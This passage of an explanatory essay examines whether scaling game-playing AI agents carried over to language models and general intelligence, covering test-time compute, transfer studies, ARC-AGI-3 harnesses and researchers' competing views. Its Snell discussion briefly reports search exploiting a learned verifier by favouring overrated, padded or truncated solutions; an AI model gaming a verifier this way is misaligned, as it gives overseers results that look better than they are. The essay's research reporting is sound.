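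Ord's division covers one pair of models from one company, and it doesn't mean that the earlier model would have improved as much by writing 30 times as many tokens. Training taught the reasoning model to use the extra length. Similarly, search added about 2,200 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, but only because a trained network guided the search.

### Where the parallel breaks down

A Go program knows the rules exactly, so every position it searches could occur in a real game. If the search reaches the end of the game, the winner is certain. A language model's reasoning has no such guarantee, since an error in one step can make all the later ones wrong. Programs can check some results, such as computer code with good tests or a formal proof, but have no comparable way to check a business plan.

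Snell and colleagues found that a learned verifier only partly fills the gap. On easy questions, searching harder for solutions that the verifier rated highly eventually made the answers worse, because the search began to find solutions that the verifier overrated, including some padded with repetitive steps and others only a step or two long. The method closest to AlphaGo Zero's tree search, which looked several steps ahead before choosing, generally did worst for the same compute. When the model revised its answers, it turned about 38% of the correct ones into incorrect ones unless a vote or the verifier chose among the versions.

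Extra thinking also cannot supply missing knowledge. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown gives the example of a person's date of birth, which a model without web access either knows or doesn't. He thinks models need a certain level of ability before longer reasoning helps, and that GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from it.

Brown disputes that reasoning models succeed only where answers are easy to check. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. There is no simple way to measure the quality of those reports. The example shows that reasoning models can be useful outside mathematics and programming, but his evidence is mainly that people like the tool, and he works for the company that sells it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the gains from test-time compute as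 dependent on the task and on the method of search or verification.

### A prediction from games

The historical link is unusually well documented. In February 2023, Brown pointed out in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that developers were scaling up training while the compute spent on each answer stayed fixed. He said the methods used in poker and Go were too specific to those games, but that a general way to use more compute at test time could bring "huge, huge gains." OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, 19 months later, so Brown's account cannot be hindsight, as Brockman's testimony about Dota could be.

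Games were only one source of the idea. By 2022, language researchers had shown that prompting a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers. Brown told Latent Space that he had expected a general method to take a long time to develop, but OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever persuaded him it might not be so hard. He also recalled that many OpenAI researchers working on reasoning were mainly trying to learn more from limited data.

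Even so, this is the best-supported case of a result from games reappearing in language models. The square-root rule for model size rests on firmer measurements, but language researchers found that rule first. In this case the game results came first, Brown used them to predict a gain in language, and later experiments found it. The trade between training and test-time compute also reappeared, at least on questions that had checkable answers and were not too hard for the model. The evidence for the exact exchange rate is much weaker, and the tree search that produced the gains in Go did not carry over.

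## Does ability gained by scaling in games transfer outside them?

A training method can work in several games without skill in one carrying over to another. AlphaZero's algorithm produced expert players of chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Only transfer tests, which give a trained agent a new task, can show whether its skill carries over.

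### From Dota to a robot hand

The method used to train OpenAI Five to play Dota also worked outside games. OpenAI had built a system called Rapid to run PPO at very large scale, and also used it to train a controller for a robotic hand to turn a block. The controller was trained entirely in simulation and then worked on a physical hand. But it learned the task from scratch and used none of the skill OpenAI Five had gained.

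Ideas also moved from robotics to Dota. Robotics researchers randomly vary their simulations so that a controller can cope with the real world. Berner and colleagues did the same in Dota, varying the heroes' starting gold, speed and health so that the agent would be ready for unusual human strategies.

OpenAI acknowledged that reinforcement learning needed so much experience that collecting it outside a game or simulation can be impractical. The method works for a robot hand because engineers can simulate one.

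### The heroes OpenAI Five never learned

OpenAI Five could only play Dota, so the closest thing to a transfer test was playing the 100 heroes it had not learned, each with its own abilities.

Berner and colleagues trained new agents with hero pools of different sizes and found that learning was about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They suggested that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similar level with about 20% more training, though learning at 0.8 times the speed would strictly take 25% more. They tested every agent in games with the same five heroes, so the experiment measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning of those five, not how well the agents played the others. It also covered only early training.

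OpenAI had less success adding heroes to its main Dota agent. After the August 2018 defeats, it spent several weeks training the agent with up to 25 heroes. The agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match in April 2019. OpenAI didn't have time to find out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents or more time to catch up. It did not report how fast an agent with no Dota experience would have learned the same heroes, so we can't tell how much the earlier training helped.

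The small hero pool also made it easier to choose a team. Irpan (2019) explained that the August 2018 version of OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning for every possible pair of teams. With 17 heroes there are about 9.8 million combinations, few enough to check. With 117 heroes there would be about 4.5 × 10^16, so the agent would have needed another method.

Later researchers trained agents with larger hero pools, but they changed the training method. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents for a similar game with pools of 20 and 40 heroes. Its method includes training one network to imitate several others, and the paper reports that this worked significantly better than picking heroes at random throughout training, as OpenAI had done.

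OpenAI Five did transfer one skill within Dota. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside humans without further training. This surprised OpenAI, which had assumed that cooperating with people would need dedicated training.

### One network for many games

Researchers then tried training one network on many games. In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, controlled a robot arm, captioned images and chatted. Gato learned mostly by imitation, and for the games it copied the recorded play of agents that had each learned a single task by reinforcement learning.

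Larger versions of Gato did better on the 604 tasks it had trained on. To test transfer, the researchers held back four tasks and gave Gato some demonstrations of each. Earlier training helped on three of them but not on the Atari game Boxing. In a separate test of stacking unfamiliar shapes, larger versions also made better use of a few demonstrations. Scale therefore helped Gato learn some new tasks, though mostly ones that resembled its training.

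Google's multi-game Decision Transformer, which Kuang-Huei Lee, Ofir Nachum and colleagues published the same year, gave a cleaner result because all its tasks were Atari games. The researchers trained networks of 10 million to 200 million parameters on recordings of 41 games and held back five others. The larger networks played the training games better, and they also did better on the five new games after training on a small amount of data from each. This is evidence that scale improves transfer between games, although the networks still needed examples of a new game before they could play it well.

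DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) could learn a new task without any change to its parameters. It trained by reinforcement learning in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates billions of tasks with different goals and rules. The agent got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it could experiment and use the results on the next attempt. On tasks it had never seen, it improved within a few minutes of play, about as fast as people did.

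Larger networks, longer memories and more training tasks all improved the Adaptive Agent's performance on unseen tasks. Of the three projects, this one provides the best evidence that scale in games can produce a general skill, in this case learning by experiment. But every test took place in XLand, with the same physics and the same kinds of rules, so the results could not show whether the skill would be useful elsewhere.

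### Language models trained on simple games

Language models allow a wider test, because the same model can play a game and answer a mathematics question. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects.

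As a comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger language model. The average scores were:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
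| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The game training included no mathematics questions, so some ability did transfer. Playing against opponents that improved also seems to have mattered. Models trained against a fixed opponent gained less, and performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random.

The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so during training Liu and colleagues judged each result against the average for that role in that game. When they left out this correction, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

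### Did the games teach reasoning?

The three models that gained 8 to 10 points were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. The two that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning to use existing knowledge in an orderly way, a skill that many kinds of training could teach.

The game results support this explanation. Before self-play, the 4-billion-parameter base model did worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing moves at random. Averaged over six games, it won 18.7% of its matches against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play and 59.5% after. An instruction-tuned model that the study had not trained on games won 57.6%. Self-play therefore brought the base model to about the level that ordinary instruction training reaches.

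Training on Kuhn poker alone, a three-card game, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the question sets by about nine points, to 43.4%. Adding the other two games raised it only another 1.1 points. It seems unlikely that the model learned enough mathematics from such a simple game to account for the nine-point gain.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned habits of reasoning in games and applied them to mathematics. They had another language model look for three such habits in the written reasoning. By late in training, the trained model was working through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It was calculating expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures show that the model reasoned in similar ways in both, but they can't show that it learned to do so from the games.

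Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that one Qwen model improved by about 21 percentage points on a mathematics test even when its rewards were random, while Llama models hardly improved. Qwen models may therefore be unusually easy to improve with almost any reinforcement learning, which is another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues' random-opponent experiment is evidence that pure chance does not explain their gains. A stricter control would reward a base model only for giving complete, correctly formatted answers, and then test it on the same questions.

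### Snake as a substitute for mathematics problems

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, ran a similar test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text and had already been trained to follow instructions. In one task, Snake, the model saw a position and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the other, Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. The model received a reward right after each answer, so the training was closer to answering questions and having each answer checked than to playing a whole game.

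They compared the result with MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Test | Original model | Trained on both games | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Arithmetic about pictures of objects | 54.9% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| College subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% | 46.4% |

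The game-trained model's large lead over MM-Eureka in geometry is misleading because it comes from only one of the two tests. MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics problems, scored 3.8% on that test, while the original model scored 45.6%, so MM-Eureka may have failed to answer in the expected form. On the other test, MM-Eureka beat the game-trained model by 53.1% to 51.0%. Outside geometry, the two kinds of training gave similar results. Games could therefore replace mathematics problems as training material, which is useful because a program can generate as many game positions as a developer wants.

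Xie and colleagues used stronger controls than those in *SPIRAL*. The original model averaged 49.1% on the first three tests. Training on Snake raised the average to 62.3% with correct labels, but only to 49.4% when randomly chosen moves were marked as correct. The model must therefore have learned from which moves were rewarded, not just from practice in writing answers. Training it to imitate the Snake answers, instead of using reinforcement learning, lowered the average to 47.2%.

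The mathematics gain depended on hints that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for the Snake instructions, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. From a baseline of 47.7%, Snake training raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with the hints but only 0.3 points without them. The large gain on arithmetic questions about pictures appeared with or without the hints.

Xie and colleagues also tried the model on seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 points of that gain came from Ms. Pac-Man. The model did no better at Pong and worse at Breakout.

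Neither study fitted a scaling law for transfer, and the evidence on whether more game training would help is mixed. The first 16,000 Snake examples raised the average by 11 points, to 60.1%, and the next 20,000 raised it by another 2.2 points, to 62.3%. Liu and colleagues reported that their gains began to level off, although each of their runs took only about 200 GPU-hours, a five-hundredth of Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Liu and colleagues also called it an open question whether their method would work with more complex games.

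### General models in unfamiliar games

Transfer from general training to games has had much larger effects than transfer from games to other tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, some games are kept hidden so that models can't memorise them.

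The score depends on the number of actions, not just on whether the player succeeds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The maximum is 1, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a model solved some levels but used many more actions than that person. Human testers solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

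At the benchmark's release, the best score The Decoder reported was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An April revision of the benchmark's paper reported 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another.

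ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It says Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the position. Claude Opus 5 had turned some games into algebra. Both models seem to have applied skills from mathematics and programming to games.

### What the harness changes

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. A language model doesn't automatically retain the reasoning behind its last move. The harness determines how much of that reasoning the model gets back.

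With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed old material when the record became too long. Neither change gives the model information about the game. The Provider Adapter cost about $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

OpenAI had shown the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The model was the same, so much of the earlier failure came from lost memory.

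A harness can also supply the ability that the test is supposed to measure. With a harness designed by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, therefore ruled out harnesses built for it in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report them.

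By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate result, but 62.7% is the better figure to compare with earlier scores. A score of 62.7% would result, for example, from finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline.

### Had the models practised similar puzzles?

Because the games are hidden, a model can't memorise their solutions, but its developer can still train it on similar games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not explained the improvement. Training on similar games is a plausible reason, though there is no direct evidence of it.

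Results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, fit this suspicion. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another puzzle that mixed its rules in an unusual way.

OpenAI offers some evidence from commercial games. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Players have written a great deal about Pokémon, and there are guides to the original Slay the Spire, so these successes probably depended partly on that writing.

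If developers did train their models on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is transfer from one set of games to another, as in XLand. The rest of the rise is still beyond any agent trained on a single game.

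## Was scaling in games a step towards general intelligence?

No agent trained from scratch on a single game has done well at unrelated tasks. The game projects may still have been progress towards general intelligence, because a project that produces a narrow agent can test part of the method for making a general one. Some researchers see the game results as early evidence for a general method. Others think the game projects used the right method and language model researchers abandoned it, or that working on games was a misstep, or that skill gained from so much practice is weak evidence of intelligence.

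### Two claims called the scaling hypothesis

"The scaling hypothesis" can mean either of two claims, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) call weak and strong in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law in training compute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls.

The weak hypothesis is easy to test, since it would be false if the loss stopped falling as compute grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think it is uninteresting on its own, because people care about the loss only because it is connected to what models can do. The strong hypothesis matters more, but in its usual form no result could refute it. Its supporters expect abilities to appear unpredictably, so they don't say which ability should appear at what scale. If one fails to appear, they can always say the model was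 too small.

In games, the weak hypothesis corresponds to the scaling laws for playing strength in Hex, Connect Four and StarPilot. The strong hypothesis would require an agent to gain abilities useful outside its game. Someone can therefore accept every law fitted to game agents and still deny that games were a step towards general intelligence.

### Games as early evidence for a general recipe

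The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a well-known case for the strong hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more data and harder tasks. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of them. (Branwen also writes of a "weak scaling hypothesis", but he means the view he attributes to DeepMind, that researchers must invent the parts of intelligence one by one and then scale up each part.)

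Some of his evidence comes from game-playing agents, including AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. The results most relevant to generality come from CoinRun and the other Procgen games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen. Similarly, OpenAI's robot-hand controller, trained on millions of variations of the simulation, learned to test how the hand was behaving and adjust to it. Nobody built these general skills in, but with enough variety in training, learning them was easier than memorising every case.

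Text contains far more variety than a game. Branwen describes what a model has to learn as its predictions improve, measured in bits per character:

| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | About 5 |
| Words and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words occur together | Just under 3 |
| Sentences that start to make sense | About 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
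| As much as a human reader | About 0.7 |

A language model's later improvements are small but difficult. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Knowing whether a person in a story is still alive gains even less. Branwen argues that a model that keeps improving must eventually learn such things, because it has already learned everything easier. By contrast, a Connect Four agent needs only more skill at Connect Four to gain the last few rating points.

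A comparison of compute supports his emphasis on variety. Branwen notes that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Twice the compute can hardly explain why GPT-3 could translate, do some arithmetic and pick up a new task from a few examples, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

Amodei also treats games and text as two uses of one recipe. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still held the hypothesis in his 2017 memo, which lists seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two techniques for keeping the calculations stable. Objectives that work at any scale include predicting text and reaching a goal for a reward.

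Amodei says he saw at OpenAI how important broad training data is. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and generalised poorly to other text, while GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and generalised better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

Both men have become more confident. In 2020 Branwen asked whether laboratories would soon be discussing much larger models that also learned from images and video and formed the basis of a reinforcement learning agent trained on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to the essay. Amodei put the odds at 50% when he first saw language models scale in 2019. He now gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

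### Games as the right recipe and text as a detour

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that make use of growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess and Go were two of his main examples. Many people have used the essay to justify scaling up language models, but Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that these models may turn out to be among the methods that lose, because they rely on a huge amount of human knowledge as well as massive computation. He expects them to reach the limits of human data and lose to systems that learn from experience, as AlphaGo, which began with human games, lost to AlphaZero.

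Sutton also objects that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent learns by acting, seeing what happens and correcting its expectations. Predicting the next token has no effect on the world, so he doesn't count it as a goal. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, and the model has no way to check its knowledge.

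David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, developed this view with Sutton and two colleagues in "Reward is Enough" (2021). They proposed that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. To keep itself fed, for example, a squirrel needs to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and anticipate what other squirrels will do. On this view, AlphaZero stayed narrow because Go is a simple environment. Winning at Go doesn't require language or navigation, so maximising its reward didn't lead AlphaZero to learn either.

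In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton concede that the methods used in games did not carry over from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. But they argue that agents lost the valuable ability to discover knowledge for themselves when researchers switched to human text. They want agents that learn continuously, over months or years, from the measured results of their actions.

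Silver has since left DeepMind to test this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that it raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for the investment firm Sequoia, one of the company's backers, describes the goal as a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. The company has no product yet and probably won't for quite some time, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), in the AI publication Transformer. So far, the funding shows only that some investors find the idea plausible.

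### Games as a misstep

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that the years when everyone was applying reinforcement learning to games were "a bit of a misstep". He wanted an agent that could do work such as an accountant's, and couldn't see how games would lead to one.

His own alternative also came too early. As part of OpenAI's Universe project, he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An untrained agent pressing keys and clicking at random almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from.

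Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, and an untrained agent has a 1 in 50 chance of choosing each one. It will succeed about once in 10^17 attempts. If pretraining raises the chance of each correct action to one half, the agent will succeed about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

Karpathy therefore thinks researchers tried to train agents by reward too early. They first needed a network with good representations, the internal features that let it recognise what it is dealing with. Pretraining on text supplied these, and developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models. But he doesn't think pretraining is ideal. It teaches a model both facts and general ways of solving problems, and he suspects the facts sometimes hinder it on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much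 of that factual knowledge and keep the problem-solving ability, which he calls the "cognitive core".

The game projects look better if they are judged as preparation for later work on language models. Developers now train language models with descendants of PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and Brown used the benefits of search in poker and Go to predict those of reasoning models. These examples show that the methods were useful, but not that improving a Dota agent brought it closer to doing unrelated work such as accounting.

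Karpathy's preferred order has become standard practice. According to Transformer, frontier models in 2026 get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and reinforcement learning improves how they use it. In 2025 Karpathy still expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like employees, an estimate he said came from experience and intuition.

### Skill bought with practice

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy as much of it as they want with built-in knowledge or training data. Very roughly,

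intelligence = skill gained on new tasks / (prior knowledge + practice).

OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five practised for about 45,000 years of Dota. If a professional player has practised for ten years, the agent needed about 4,500 times as much experience to win under restricted rules. We would expect a narrow system to improve steadily with more practice. In the extreme case, a program that stored the best move for every chess position would play perfectly but couldn't learn any other game.

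The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection to AlphaZero in "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018). He disputed the claim that it had learned from nothing, because DeepMind had given it the rules, a tree search and a type of network suited to board games. The result therefore showed the value of combining learning with the right built-in structure. A tree search helps a lot in Go but little in understanding a story. DeepMind answered part of this objection in 2019 with MuZero, which learned its own model of how each game worked, although it still used a built-in tree search.

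The high scores of 2026 on Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have practised. But the benchmark counts only the actions taken during the test, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account everything the model learned beforehand. A model can therefore learn efficiently within a game even if it learned inefficiently over its whole training.

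Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. In 2026 a few small companies support this approach, such as Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March. The company's early results don't yet show an advantage. Its system designed a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but an ordinary language model produced something similar when journalists at Transformer gave it the same problem.

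### Is steady improvement at one task evidence of generality?

Branwen and Amodei's evidence is that the same few ingredients worked in Go, Dota, speech recognition and text. They don't claim that improvement in a single game proves much. The method worked across these domains, even though each game agent it produced was narrow.

Chollet's definition suggests the reply that much of the generality belongs to people if they have to choose the task, write the simulator, define the reward and start again for each game. Sutton, surprisingly, partly agrees. He told Patel that when networks generalise well, researchers have kept trying alternatives until they found one that did. The training method finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that will also work on new ones. He added that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", which is a large gap in an approach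 he thinks was right.

Sutton overstates the case. CoinRun agents did transfer to new levels, and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned new tasks in XLand within minutes. But both needed varied training that researchers had to design, so the results support Branwen's emphasis on variety more than they support scaling up one game.

Game scores are also easy to misread because we tend to interpret them as we would a person's. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, so a single test can be evidence of general ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that nobody has established this for machines. Commentators credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, but its results lacked the pattern of correlations that makes an IQ score meaningful in people. Similarly, a chess program's success shows only that it can play chess, whereas a child who becomes good at chess has probably also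 shown an ability to learn and concentrate that will help at school.

The strong hypothesis would be easier to judge if its supporters predicted specific abilities. Branwen forecast that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of about 1.24, down from 1.73. He answered "I don't know" to his own question about what the larger model would be able to do.

He also thought that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he had calculated the two figures using logarithms with different bases. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by only about 25%. The correction makes his expectation of large gains from the next 28% fall more reasonable, but we still can't tell from it which abilities to expect.

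A decisive experiment would vary the amount of training and the number of games separately. Researchers could train some agents on one game, increasing compute up to a thousandfold, and others on one to a thousand games with compute held fixed. They would then test every agent on the same unfamiliar tasks, including some that are not games. They would register their predictions in advance, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin advise.

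If more practice at one game steadily improved performance on unrelated tasks, Chollet's and Marcus's objection would fail. If only the number of games mattered, Branwen would be right about variety, and the smooth curves for single games would not have been evidence of generality. If neither helped outside games, the strong hypothesis would fail for game training, regardless of the results for text. The existing evidence suggests that the number and variety of games are what matter, but no study has made the full comparison.

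### Did pretraining supply a missing ingredient or replace experience?

Karpathy and Amodei think an agent should first learn from text and then from experience. Patel put this to Sutton, who agreed that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle. But he said that in practice researchers become locked into that approach and lose to people with more scalable methods.

The evidence from games supports Sutton less clearly than he suggests. AlphaZero needed no human games, but AlphaStar imitated human players, and OpenAI Five relied on extra rewards that its team designed. Even random play wins some games of Go, whereas random actions rarely succeed at most real tasks, as with Karpathy's web pages.

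Sutton's better argument is that language models need trillions of tokens, far more than any person reads, which suggests that people have a better way of learning. Karpathy and Amodei answer that people don't start from nothing. Evolution has already prepared an animal's brain by the time it is born, which is why a zebra can run within minutes. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and says that trained models adapt well to new information in a long context.

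Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave Patel a reason to doubt this answer. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals to see and move, but too little time to prepare people for mathematics or programming. People still learn both from relatively few examples, so he infers that the human brain has a better general method of learning, not just better built-in knowledge.

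This is a serious objection to the idea that pretraining replaces evolution. But it doesn't support returning to the way game agents were trained, because agents trained from scratch have also needed far more experience than people, as Hilton and colleagues estimated for Dota. Sutton and Silver's proposal therefore needs a better learning algorithm as well as a richer environment.

Ineffable could provide the clearest test. If a system with no human data learned to prove important new theorems, or to use language by interacting with people, pretraining would no longer look necessary for general ability. Another superhuman game player would be much weaker evidence, since AlphaZero already was one. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that Ineffable's first result will come from games or simulated environments, an 18% chance that it will come from mathematics, and a 23% chance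 that there will be no result by the end of 2028.

An opposite result would count against Sutton. Suppose developers put a language model into an unfamiliar job and let it learn for months from the consequences of its actions. If it kept improving and didn't forget its earlier skills, that would show that human text is a good foundation for learning from experience.

### Has the age of scaling ended?

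Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's bet on scale, so his apparent change of mind in November 2025 attracted attention. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said that the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

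He was also cautious about reviving the methods used in games. Self-play had appealed to him because it turns compute into training data without human text. But agents that compete with each other, as in past projects, develop only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He thinks the idea survives in a different form, where one model is rewarded for finding mistakes in another's work.

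Many people took him to mean that scaling had stopped working, but he corrected this on 28 November, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He wrote that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. In Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's terms, he accepts something like the weak hypothesis but doubts that the strong one covers the ability to learn as well as people do.

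Progress in 2026 contradicts the popular version of Sutskever's claim. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply, though better training methods may explain part of that. The corrected version is harder to assess because Sutskever won't discuss his ideas about what is missing. He also has a stake in the answer, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue those ideas. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, has the opposite stake, yet he gives about a 50% chance that general intelligence still needs one or two big ideas.

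Researchers could test Sutskever's claim that something important is missing by measuring how much practice models of different sizes need to learn a new skill reliably. The claim would be wrong if larger models needed less and less practice until they matched people. It would be right if the amount levelled off well above what a person needs while the loss continued to fall.

### Are there rewards outside games?

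A game ends with a clear result, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but founding a company may bring no clear result for ten years. Sutton told Patel that an agent can handle such delays with a value function, which predicts how well things will eventually turn out. Each change in the prediction serves as an immediate reward.

Suppose a founder's estimated chance of success is 5%. Signing the first customer raises it to 8%, a reward of 3 points, and losing an important engineer lowers it to 6%, a penalty of 2. If the company succeeds, the changes add up to 95 points, the difference between the final 100% and the original 5%. The agent gets feedback throughout the ten years instead of only at the end.

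This worked in chess, where taking a piece usually makes a win more likely. But AlphaZero could learn its predictions from millions of finished games, while a founder may see only one or two companies through to the end in a lifetime. People make up for this partly by learning from accounts of other companies, which favours Karpathy's order of training.

Language model training has made less use of value functions than game training did. PPO trains one, but GRPO does not. Patel recalled that DeepSeek had found it difficult to predict whether a partly finished solution would succeed. Sutskever expects researchers to solve this, but he says the same results are possible without a value function, only more slowly.

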